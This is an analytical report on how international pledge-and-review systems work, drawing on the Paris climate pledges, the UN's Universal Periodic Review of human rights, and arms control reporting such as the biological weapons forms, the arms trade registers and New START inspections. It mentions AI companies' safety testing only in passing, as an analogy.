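The United States left the Paris Agreement under President Trump in November 2020, rejoined under President Biden in February 2021, and left again in January 2026. In December 2024, weeks before Trump returned to office, the Biden administration had pledged to cut emissions to 61–66% below 2005 levels by 2035.

Removing the American pledge raises projected warming by about 0.1°C in UNEP's estimate, or 0.06–0.07°C in Climate Action Tracker's. The increase mainly reflects the loss of promised cuts that the new administration wouldn't have tried to make even if the United States had stayed. UNEP's projection for current policies was 2.8°C in both 2025 and 2026. Counting the pledge while the United States was formally a member had made the total look better than it was.

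Emissions in the United States have risen as well. They increased by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than in any other country, because of growing demand for electricity and a return to coal.

The withdrawal counts seriously against a system whose main advantage is supposed to be participation. The agreement required very little of the United States that a president couldn't ignore, and Trump left anyway. But other governments kept submitting pledges after the withdrawal took effect, and 163 were in by November 2026. The withdrawal hasn't so far caused the system to collapse, though some governments may have promised less because of it.

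### What governments decided in Antalya

Governments had a chance to respond to the weak totals at COP31, the annual climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. They failed to agree on its main declaration, the "Antalya pact". The European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours because it lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

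Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the European Union. They report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels, while more than 100 developing countries belonged to groups that wouldn't support a plan to do so. Their account comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' climate policies.

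An earlier draft of the pact would have asked governments to revisit and strengthen their pledges before the next stocktake. Without the pact, that request didn't pass. Governments also postponed two less prominent decisions that matter for the pledge cycle. One was on a programme for discussing how to cut emissions faster, and the other was on guidance about what a pledge should contain, which could have made pledges easier to compare.

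The conference did adopt decisions on 36 other agenda items, including climate finance and adaptation to a warmer world, by the presidency's count (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a goal of meeting 35% of consumers' energy use with electricity by 2035. A common target like this is closer to the uniform minimum that worked well in laboratory games, although joining is voluntary and nobody enforces it.

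Antalya also casts doubt on the value of the veto. In Harstad's bargaining model, parties offer more because they fear that someone will refuse the deal. Governments at these conferences decide by consensus, so each of them can block a joint declaration. Several did so in Antalya, and the conference ended without one. The model allows for such delays, but it assumes that the parties will return to a deal they all want, and it isn't clear that oil exporters and small island states want the same deal.

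### Which governments keep their pledges?

Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg surveyed more than 800 experts on climate policy about countries' pledges for *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022). The experts rated Europe's pledges as both the most ambitious and the most credible, and had much less confidence in the United States. The quality and stability of a country's political institutions explained differences in credibility better than economic costs and benefits did.

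These are forecasts by well-informed experts, who may partly have been rating countries they admired. The American withdrawal fits their predictions, but Canada and New Zealand fit less well. Both have strong institutions, yet Climate Action Tracker now lists them alongside the United States as countries that are reversing their climate policies. Good institutions may help a government carry out its plans without stopping the next government from changing them.

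Compliance is hard to judge yet because the 2030 targets aren't due. UNEP expects more warming from current policies than from the pledges, so governments as a group don't seem to be on course to keep them. A country can also meet its pledge by accident, as when the pandemic helped the United States meet its Copenhagen pledge of a 17% cut by 2020 by shutting down much of its economy.

### Did the questioning change anything?

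It is hard to find evidence that governments have changed course because others questioned them. The questioning sessions under the Paris rules began only in 2025, too late to have much influence on the latest pledges. But rich countries have faced similar questions since 2014 under an earlier arrangement, and Australia's experience shows why the effect is difficult to detect.

In 2015 China, Brazil and the United States all sent Australia pointed questions about its climate target and policies. That August Australia pledged to cut emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2030, and in 2020 it submitted the same target again despite years of criticism. It raised the figure to 43% in June 2022, a few weeks after an election brought a new government to power. The questions may have given Australian campaigners something to quote, which is how Keohane and Oppenheimer expect review to work, but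 the timing suggests that the election mattered much more.

There is clearer evidence that the stocktake influenced pledges. In 2023 it produced a call to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to move away from fossil fuels, and the UN secretariat found "positive uptake" of its results in the new pledges. But the rules require governments to explain how the stocktake informed their pledges, so some may have just added a mention of it to plans they had already made. The International Energy Agency found that the pace of cuts didn't increase, which suggests that any influence on overall ambition was small.

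### When ambition rose and when it stalled

Ambition rose most clearly in late 2020 and 2021. The European Union raised its target for 2030 from a 40% cut to 55%, measured from 1990. Japan went from 26% to 46%, measured from 2013, and the United States returned with a pledge to halve its emissions from 2005 levels. The European Union and Japan already had targets for 2030, so their increases did not come from moving the date. The earlier American pledge was a cut of 26–28% by 2025. The new one moved the date to 2030 but also required much faster cuts.

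These increases coincided with political changes in the largest economies. European leaders were already preparing a climate law, and Biden had made climate a priority of American diplomacy. Japan announced its new target at a summit that Biden hosted. Pressure from an important ally may have helped, but it didn't come from the agreement's formal reviews. The Paris Agreement seems to have provided a deadline for governments to announce something and a public occasion for doing so.

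The same rules produced very little in 2025 and 2026, when the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement and several other governments were weakening their climate policies. So the five-year cycle doesn't seem able to raise ambition by itself. It can probably help willing governments raise their pledges together, but it gives unwilling ones little reason to raise theirs.

The ratchet effect may also be holding pledges down. In 2025 China promised to cut its emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035, a target that many analysts expect it to beat. China may have aimed low to keep its next pledge easy, or it may just be unsure how fast its economy will change. We can't tell which from the pledge alone.

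## Can governments judge each other fairly? The human rights record

Under the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) of human rights, unlike in the Paris climate system, governments formally recommend improvements to each other. Since 2008, United Nations members have taken turns presenting their records and answering questions from the others. Every member took part for three full cycles, and the reviews have produced tens of thousands of written recommendations. Researchers have used these to check whether governments are more lenient with their friends.

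### How a review works

The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected governments, runs the reviews. It set out the rules in its *Report to the General Assembly on the Fifth Session of the Council* (2007).

1. **Three documents.** The government describes its own record in up to 20 pages. The UN human rights office compiles up to 10 pages of findings from UN experts and committees. It then summarizes, in another 10 pages, what campaign groups and other outsiders have sent in.
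2. **Three rapporteurs.** The Council draws three of its members by lot to organize the review and prepare the report. The country under review can ask for one of them to come from its own region, and it can ask once for a replacement.
3. **The session.** The country sends a delegation to Geneva. Any UN member can question it and make recommendations. Campaign groups can watch but not speak.
4. **The answer.** The government says which recommendations it supports. The report lists the rest as "noted", with any comments the government wants to add.
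5. **Adoption.** The full Council spends up to an hour on the report and adopts it. Campaign groups can comment at this stage.
6. **The next round.** Four to five years later the country returns, and the others ask what it did about the previous recommendations.

This is only partly a pledge-and-review system. The standards come mostly from the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties each country has joined, although a country's voluntary promises also count. But the list of recommendations a government supports works much like a pledge. The government chooses from recommendations made by other governments. It doesn't have to choose difficult ones or go further than last time, and there is no stocktake.

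### What governments ask of each other

Edward McMahon, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, devised a five-point scale for how much action a recommendation calls for. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | Share your experience of prison reform |
| 2 | Continuing | Continue your efforts to improve prisons |
| 3 | Considering | Consider reducing the use of pre-trial detention |
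| 4 | General | Take measures against overcrowding |
| 5 | Specific | Ratify the treaty that lets UN inspectors visit prisons |

The scale measures how precise a request is, which isn't quite the same as how demanding it is. A government can take the specific step of ratifying a treaty and then ignore it. Still, reviewers can check in the next round whether a country has ratified a treaty, whereas they can hardly ever show that it failed to "continue its efforts".

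UPR Info, a Geneva nonprofit that follows the reviews, uses the scale in its public database. Two entries from May 2019 illustrate how governments often respond. One recommendation, which UPR Info rated level 5, asked a Latin American or Caribbean country to resume cooperation with the UN human rights office and admit UN experts who had asked to visit. The government only noted it. The other, rated level 1, asked a country to strengthen its cooperation with UN organizations and human rights bodies, and the government supported it.

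In the first cycle, from 2008 to 2012, governments made about 21,000 recommendations and accepted nearly three quarters of them. Roughly a third were specific, and governments accepted those less often than the vaguer ones.

An acceptance rate can therefore rise without any government agreeing to do more. Suppose a country supports 90% of the 60 vague recommendations it receives and half of the 40 specific ones, for a total of 74 out of 100. If friendly governments add 50 more vague recommendations and it supports 90% of those too, its acceptance rate rises to 79%, but it still supports only 20 specific recommendations.

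The format also makes detailed criticism difficult. A session typically lasts three and a half hours, with 70 minutes for the country under review and 140 for all the other governments together (Terman and Voeten 2017, *The relational politics of shame*). At Israel's review in 2013, 73 delegations spoke, which would have given each just under two minutes. A delegation can name a problem in that time but can do little to test the government's answer.

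### How many recommendations lead to action?

UPR Info's *Beyond Promises* (2014) is the broadest attempt to count how many recommendations countries have carried out. About halfway between the first and second reviews, UPR Info asked governments, national human rights institutions and campaign groups in 165 countries what had happened to the recommendations. It concluded that 48% had "triggered action", meaning that the country had carried them out fully or in part.

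The method relies on the people involved to assess their own work or their opponents'. UPR Info scored each answer and averaged the scores. If a government reported that it had fully carried out a recommendation (a score of 1) and a campaign group reported that nothing had happened (a score of 0), the average was 0.5. The recommendation then counted as partly implemented, and therefore as having triggered action, even though the two sides disagreed about whether anything had changed.

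Even an accurate 48% would include changes that governments would have made anyway, especially when the recommendation asked them to continue something. UPR Info's *Annual Report 2022* (2024) mentions a later study of the UPR's real-world impact that emphasized best practices. Such a study can show how reviews help, but not how often they do.

A recommendation is most likely to help through people in the reviewed country who already want the change, as Keohane and Oppenheimer expect of climate pledges. In the UPR, they can also influence what their government pledges, because campaigners can ask friendly embassies before the review to raise their demand.

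Nauru, a small Pacific island state, is a possible example. At its first review in 2011 it agreed to decriminalise sex between men, and it did so in 2016. The review gave supporters of the change a public commitment to point to. But Nauru was replacing its whole criminal code, so it might have dropped the offence anyway.

Israel's 2013 review is a more disputed example. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review*, the Israeli delegation said it had considered the recommendations from its first review, including those on how military law in the West Bank treats minors. Israel had set up a juvenile military court there and raised the age of majority from 16 to 18. Slovenia welcomed the progress on children in military detention, while Nicaragua and Oman complained that Israel had not carried out many other recommendations. The changes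 were real, but the delegation had a strong incentive to present them as a response to the review, and Israel's courts and human rights groups had been pressing on the same issues.

These cases suggest that recommendations sometimes help reformers, but they don't support giving the UPR credit for nearly half of everything it recommends.

### Friends are gentler, but governments listen to them more

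Terman and Voeten used the UPR to study how politics affects criticism between governments. They examined more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two cycles. For each pair of countries, they looked at four kinds of political tie:

- whether the two had similar positions in world politics
- whether they had a formal military alliance
- whether one sold weapons to the other
- whether one gave the other humanitarian aid

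They then asked whether governments criticize their partners less severely, and whether a government responds differently to the same request when it comes from a partner.

Terman and Voeten found strong evidence that governments are more lenient toward their strategic partners. But when partners did criticize each other, the country under review accepted their recommendations more often than very similar recommendations from countries with weaker ties.

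One explanation is that criticism from a friend is more believable. A government can dismiss a rival's complaint as a political attack, since the rival would probably have attacked it anyway. A friend risks some goodwill by complaining, so its complaint suggests that it cares about the problem. In *When does shaming work*, an interview with UChicago News, Terman similarly says that leaders usually criticize friends only over norms they feel strongly about, but condemn rivals whether or not they care about the norm. In a summary of her later research for Public Seminar, she adds that criticism from rivals often backfires by provoking defiance.

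The acceptance rate may instead be high because friendly governments recommend what they expect their partners to accept. They may ask in private beforehand, or know the partner well enough to guess. Comparing similar recommendations rules out the possibility that friends just ask for easier things, but two requests on the same subject can still differ in timing and tone. Accepting a recommendation is also only a statement, and a government might accept an ally's request out of politeness but do no more about it than about a rival's.

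A biased peer review can still be useful. Governments that criticize only their rivals still bring abuses into the open, and those that occasionally criticize a friend may have real influence. But the amount of criticism a country receives is a misleading measure of its record, because a country with many powerful friends can get a milder review than an isolated country with the same record. North Korea also takes part, and its recommendations mostly favour governments that are politically close to it. The same bias could arise wherever reviewers have other business with each other, including among AI companies that test each other's models.

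### Would independent experts do better?

A second human rights review system allows a rough comparison. Each of the main UN human rights treaties has a committee of independent experts, called a treaty body, that examines the countries that have joined the treaty.

| | Universal Periodic Review | Treaty bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Governments | Experts whom governments nominate and elect |
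| Countries covered | All 193 UN members | Those that have joined the treaty |
| Subject | The whole human rights record | The rights in one treaty |
| If the country stays away | The Council postpones the review | The committee can go ahead without it |

Valentina Carraro compared the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) with the UN treaty bodies in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (2019), using interviews and a survey of people involved in them. Participants tended to see the UPR's strength as the pressure that governments put on each other. They thought the treaty bodies were better at helping governments learn and at giving an accurate picture of a country's problems.

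This is the usual trade-off between peer review and expert review. The evidence is limited, though, because Carraro measured how insiders judged the two systems, not what happened to people in prison. Officials may remember an embarrassing session in front of other governments better than a technical report that led to a useful change.

Experts also struggle to get governments to turn up on time. The International Service for Human Rights, a campaign group in Geneva, notes that many countries have avoided treaty-body scrutiny by deferring reviews or failing to appear. Its examples include Nicaragua before three committees and Russia before another. By contrast, it cites the UPR's fixed cycle as evidence that a regular timetable can work. Treaty bodies can still review an absent country and publish a judgement, but the government isn't there to answer questions or commit itself to anything.

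Milewicz and Goodin make a different case for review by peers in *Deliberative Capacity Building through International Organizations* (2018), arguing that repeated reviews make governments better at discussing human rights problems and dealing with them. To prepare, ministries have to collect information, talk to each other and consult campaign groups. They then explain their decisions to other governments, which will face the same questions when their turn comes. A few years later they repeat the process with more experience, and have to defend their record.

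On this account, even a vague recommendation can be useful if it gets the justice ministry and campaigners to meet. This is close to Sabel and Victor's view that review is mainly a way of learning, and it may explain why many officials value a process that has no penalties. But the same practice could also make a government better at writing reports and handling criticism. Distinguishing these effects would require checking whether countries with more experience of review treat people better, after allowing for everything else that changed there.

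### Israel's absence in 2013

The UPR's biggest advantage over the treaty bodies is that every country takes part. UPR Info (2022) puts participation in the first three cycles at 100%. That figure is correct for completed reviews but leaves out a nine-month interruption.

Israel broke off relations with the UN Human Rights Council in March 2012, complaining of discrimination. In January 2013 it asked to defer its review, and on 29 January it became the first country not to show up for one. Under the Council's draft decision, *The non-cooperation of a State under Review with the Universal Periodic Review* (2013), the Council would call on Israel to cooperate, ask the Council's president to encourage it to do so, reschedule the review for later that year, and consider further steps if necessary. Members adopted the decision without a vote, and the president called it a precedent for similar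 cases, according to UN News' *In face of non-cooperation, UN calls on Israel to take part*.

UPR Info's *Non-cooperation with the UPR* criticized this response at the time, arguing that if staying away led only to a new date, it might become too easy for other countries to refuse as well.

Israel returned on 29 October 2013. Its ambassador credited the return to months of diplomacy with the Council, and repeated the complaint that Israel, unlike other countries, belonged to no regional group in Geneva. At the session, the United States told Israel of its "strong belief" that every UN member should take part fully. Western governments admitted Israel to their regional group soon afterwards. This suggests that concessions helped to bring Israel back, perhaps more than fear of what the Council might do.

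### The United States stays away

Twelve years later the United States boycotted its own review. It announced the boycott in August 2025, submitted no national report, and did not appear on 7 November. It had also stopped reviewing other countries from the day of President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, according to *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System* by C-Fam, a conservative American advocacy group. During Trump's first term, the United States had left the Human Rights Council but still taken part in the UPR.

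The Council responded to the United States as it had to Israel in 2013. According to a United Nations transcript (2025), it called on the United States to resume cooperation, asked the Council's president to encourage the country to do so, and moved the review to November 2026. Nobody asked for a vote. Cuba accepted the text because it followed the 2013 precedent. China also accepted it but thought it too weak, since it didn't explicitly urge the United States to submit a report.

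On 10 November 2026 the United States stayed away from its review again. The State Department told the Associated Press that "we give no credibility to the agency" and accused the Council of failing to condemn the worst abusers. Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026) reported that the Council adopted another decision by consensus, this time on "continued non-cooperation", and postponed the review until January 2027. The Council holds that a review can't go ahead unless the country takes part, so a government can block its own review by staying away.

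Campaign groups want the Council to do more. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls for consequences, and ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) urges governments to put the United States under closer scrutiny. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies have asked the UN human rights chief to present an update on the country early in 2027. The update would restore some of the lost scrutiny without American consent, but it would be a report by UN officials rather than a review by governments.

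Under the rules, once the Council has tried everything to encourage a country to cooperate, it is to "address, as appropriate, cases of persistent non-cooperation". The rules don't define "persistent" or specify what the Council may do. The Council never had to decide these points in Israel's case, because Israel came back within the year.

Terman and Voeten's results suggest that the boycott has another drawback. If governments listen most to their partners, America's allies have lost a reviewer whose criticism they might have taken seriously. This matters less if the United States would have spared them criticism anyway.

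### Nicaragua and the end of the fourth cycle

Nicaragua presented its report and heard recommendations from other governments, but refused to take part when the Council was due to adopt the outcome. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, most recently to its 65th session, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups.

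Nicaragua's delegation came to Geneva and answered questions, but left before the stage at which the Council formally records what a government has agreed to do. A simple attendance count would still include Nicaragua among the countries that took part, so a participation rate for a pledge system should count the parties that finish each step.

The American absence is more damaging than one missing country out of 193 would suggest. Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, told the Associated Press that the review system is "in big trouble" if the leading world power doesn't come or even explain why. Governments that resent the reviews may now find it easier to skip theirs. So far, though, the American and Nicaraguan cases are exceptions, and the European Union, China and Cuba all defended the principle that every country should take part.

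UPR Info's *Fourth cycle of the UPR starts on Monday* (2022) lists January 2027 as the end of the current cycle, so the new date for the United States' review falls in the cycle's last month. The Council must decide by its 64th session when to start the fifth cycle. If the United States doesn't attend in January, the Council can postpone the review into the fifth cycle, close the fourth without it, or determine what its rule on persistent non-cooperation allows.

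## Does reporting last without inspection? The arms control record

In arms control, inspection has made governments' reports easier to believe, but it hasn't made the reporting last. The human rights reviews require a government to appear in Geneva and answer questions, while some arms control agreements only require it to fill in a form once a year. Nobody has the job of checking the form. The yearly forms on biological research have lasted almost 40 years, and more governments file them now than ever. A similar register of arms sales lost more than half its participants. The United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles and counted the warheads, but their exchange of reports stopped after about twelve years.

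### The yearly biological weapons forms

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion about each other's laboratories. Experts designed the reporting forms in 1987. Governments added most of the current questions in 1991, dropped one form in 2011 and have changed little since.

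| Form | What the government reports |
|---|---|
| A | High-security laboratories and biological defence research |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Its policy on publishing biological research |
| E | Laws and regulations that carry out the treaty |
| F | Past weapons and defence programmes, back to 1946 |
| G | Factories that make vaccines for people |

Governments submitted a record 113 reports in 2024, according to a briefing by Daniel Feakes, head of the treaty's small secretariat (United Nations, 2025). By mid-August 2025 they had submitted 102, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) counts 189 treaty members, so about 60% reported in the record year. It also notes that the total has risen every year since 2017 and first passed 100 in 2023.

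| | 2020 | 2025, to mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in by the 15 April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| Countries reporting for the first time | 1 | 9 |
| Members that had never reported | 62 | 35 |

The increase followed practical help from the secretariat, which ran 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member countries between 2022 and August 2025, and rebuilt the website for submitting reports in 2024. Feakes thinks a country's first report is the hardest to produce. The training probably helped, but the pandemic and Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine also drew attention to the treaty in these years.

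Nobody verifies the reports. Feakes told governments that the forms were never designed for judging whether a country obeys the treaty. About 65% of the 2025 reports are available only to other governments.

Few of the officials who write the reports regularly read those of other countries. When the secretariat polled about 60 of them at a workshop in late 2024, 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, 34% sometimes did, and the rest rarely or never did. Intelligence agencies may read them more closely. In the same poll, 77% thought it would be useful for governments to discuss the reports together, which they don't do now.

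The Soviet Union showed early on that a report can prove little. It submitted reports from the first round in 1987 while secretly running the largest germ weapons programme in history. Western governments learned the details from a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

### Opening laboratories to visitors

Some governments have tried to make their reports more believable by inviting other countries to examine their activities. France held the first of these voluntary peer reviews in Paris in December 2013, when foreign experts questioned its officials about how they applied the treaty. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg held one jointly in 2015. In 2016 Germany let foreign experts into a military biological defence laboratory in Munich, the kind of site that form A asks about.

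The most contested visit took place in Georgia in November 2018. Russia had accused the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory in Tbilisi, of secret weapons work. Experts from more than a dozen countries toured it and found nothing that conflicted with peaceful research. Russia turned down an invitation to join them and went on making the accusation. The visit reassured governments that were open to persuasion, but it couldn't settle the dispute with Russia.

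These exercises have two weaknesses as a check. First, the host chooses the site and the guests, and a government with a secret programme is unlikely to volunteer. Second, the treaty bans purposes more than equipment. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, a country may hold dangerous organisms in types and quantities that fit a peaceful purpose. A visitor to a vaccine plant sees tanks that could grow either a vaccine or a weapon, and has to judge the plant's purpose from records and interviews.

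Hosts may still learn from peer review where their own rules have gaps, and visitors may learn what a useful inspection would need. But governments can't agree even to recommend it. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that some delegations wanted a draft text to mention voluntary measures of this kind and others opposed mentioning them. Some governments see such measures as a distraction from negotiating real verification.

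### Reports on arms sales

The UN set up its Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq built a huge arsenal from imports and invaded Kuwait. Every year the UN invites governments to report how many tanks, warplanes, warships and other major weapons they have imported and exported. Reporting to the Register is voluntary, but the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, obliges its members to file a similar report.

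Participation in the register peaked with the reports for 2001, when 126 countries took part. By the late 2010s fewer than half as many did. Slides that the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat prepared in August 2026 suggest a partial recovery:

| Year covered | Reports to the UN Register | Arms Trade Treaty reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | 80 |
| 2022 | 79 | 80 |
| 2023 | 72 | 81 |
| 2024 | 76 | 78 |
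| 2025, by August 2026 | 72 | about 70 |

The register column counts both the reports in the UN's database and others on the UN's website. Treaty members can let the UN reuse their treaty report for the register instead of filling in a second form. They did this with 31 reports for 2021 and 41 for 2024, which may account for much of the register's gain of 11 reports between those years.

Some Arms Trade Treaty members report late, so the latest year's reporting rate understates the eventual figure. The treaty's secretariat first put the rate for 2021 at 62%, but overdue reports have since raised it to 72%. For 2024, 68% of members had reported by the cut-off date used in *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026), by the campaign group Control Arms.

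New members also pull the rate down, because many of them have no national system for controlling arms sales. Among the 61 countries that owed a report in the treaty's first year, 83% had reported for 2024 when the secretariat last checked, which is much higher than the headline figure. Still, only 63% of all members have filed every report they owe, so a legal duty without a penalty hasn't been enough to get everyone to report.

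Nearly all the first reports were public, but members now also keep 31% of their reports private. This weakens an unusual advantage of trade reports, which is that outsiders can compare the seller's account with the buyer's. If one country reports selling 20 tanks and the buyer reports receiving 12, the mismatch needs explaining, even if the cause turns out to be a late delivery. Outsiders can't make this comparison when either report is private, and the Stimson Center (2025) had to leave private reports out of its analysis. Laboratory reports and AI companies' accounts of their own safety tests have no second party's report to compare them with.

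### Why governments stopped filing

The usual explanation is the burden of reporting. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that many governments have weak procedures for collecting the data, or none. Officials who prepare the biological reports describe similar problems. A third of those in the 2024 poll spent more than two weeks on the report, and some have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries.

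But the burden of reporting can't fully explain the decline. At the register's peak, many reports came from countries that had no trade to declare and only had to say so. Many of those countries stopped reporting anyway, perhaps because they saw no sign that anyone used their reports. UNIDIR also doubts that technical help will be enough to reverse the decline.

Some governments also think the register is unfair. It concentrates on trade, so a country that imports its tanks reveals more about its army than one that builds them at home.

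The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, has now left the register altogether. The National Association for Gun Rights' *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* welcomes the decision and gives opposition to gun control as its only reason, since the reports can include small arms. The administration may have had other reasons.

### How New START combined reports with inspections

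New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments checked compliance with these limits in several steps.

1. Twice a year, each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and where it kept them. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number.
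2. Between lists, each side notified the other when it moved a weapon, changed its status or destroyed it. They exchanged more than 25,000 of these messages.
3. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried.
4. The inspectors then picked a missile. The hosts opened it, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them.
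5. Satellites watched the bases the rest of the time. The treaty forbade either side to interfere with them.

The lists and the inspections depended on each other. The inspectors needed a declared number to compare their count with. That number would have been only a claim without an inspection, because satellite images can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside.

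Inspectors could deter cheating by checking a small sample of missiles. If 5 of a base's 20 missiles secretly carry an extra warhead, an inspector who picks a missile at random has a 25% chance of finding one that does. If the country cheats in the same way at every base, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, after four inspections and 94% after ten. The treaty allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons.

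### How the exchange broke down

The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending data. The United States responded by withholding its own. Both said they would keep to the limits, but from then on neither could count the other's warheads.

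The inspections worked for nine years and ended because of a war that had little to do with missile numbers. Each side had shared its data only because the other did, so once Russia stopped, the United States had little reason to continue.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Mamrov (2026) recalls in *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state media, that Putin had pledged to keep the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue, and that Washington had shown no interest in Putin's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China.

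In late September a Kremlin spokesman was still complaining that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

The presidents of the United States, Russia and China then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. For now, that promise is all that has replaced the twice-yearly lists and 18 inspections. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also set no timetable, and Putin said it wouldn't force anyone to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

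Bringing in China will be difficult. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. China therefore has less reason to accept a limit. One hopeful sign is that President Xi's statement before the talks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first.

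### Two reviews that need everyone's agreement

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also has inspectors, who check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't building them. Its members meet about every five years to review how well they are keeping it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had.

The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over a sentence in the final draft stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the draft forward and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

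The board of the UN's nuclear agency had already found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Many governments wanted the conference to express concern about this, but it couldn't act on the finding without Iran's agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, since a single dispute has now prevented agreement at each of the last three. That might produce more agreed documents, but it would also take some of the most serious cases off the agenda. The treaty and its inspections continue regardless, because neither depends on the conference reaching agreement.

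Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are trying to strengthen the treaty, which has no inspections. They negotiated over a binding inspection system in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group has met since 2023 to prepare proposals for a review conference in 2027. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). On the last day, they settled the part on yearly reports.

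Any government can reopen an agreed paragraph if the whole package fails, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks. The remaining paragraphs include some of the hardest questions. One is whether countries may refuse to export sensitive biological equipment to each other, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested.

On verification, governments have agreed only that the 2027 conference should set up another group to discuss it. They still disagree over whether the text should mention legally binding measures. The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. An Italian ambassador who led the previous review conference warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members couldn't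 even agree on a programme of work at their annual meeting in December 2025.

### Are partial reports worth having?

Defenders of the yearly BWC forms argue that they are useful even when many are missing and nobody checks them. One benefit is that, to fill them in, a government has to find out which dangerous laboratories it has, and ministries that rarely deal with each other have to talk. Milewicz and Goodin make a similar argument about human rights reviews. The argument seems plausible for a country that has never listed its laboratories, but a country that has reported for 30 years probably gains less.

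The other supposed benefit is that reports expose outliers. If a country declares no high-security laboratory but its scientists publish work that would require one, a careful reader will notice. But this requires someone to read the reports closely. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list a lack of analysis among the system's main weaknesses, along with low participation, restricted access and doubts about whether the reports are accurate and complete.

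A missing report is an even weaker signal. Bhutan told the working group that the main obstacle to reporting was a lack of resources, not political will, and other delegations agreed. Most of the 35 countries that have never reported are therefore more likely to be short of staff than to be hiding weapons. The Soviet Union reported from the start, even though it was hiding weapons.

### What went with lasting reporting and with decline

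| System | Duty to report | Check on the reports | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC forms | Governments disagree on whether there is one | None | More reports almost every year, most of them private |
| UN Register | None | Comparing buyers' and sellers' reports | Far below its peak, with some recovery |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Legal | Comparing buyers' and sellers' reports | About 70% of members report, and more do so privately |
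| New START | Legal | Inspections and satellites | Full exchange until 2020, none after 2023 |

Reporting grew where a secretariat trained officials and made the forms easier to submit. Letting governments report privately may have kept some of them reporting, although it made the reports less useful to everyone else. Declines in reporting coincided with duplicate forms, no visible use for the data, and a feeling that the rules exposed some countries more than others. Four systems are too few to separate these causes. A legal duty to report made less difference than one might expect.

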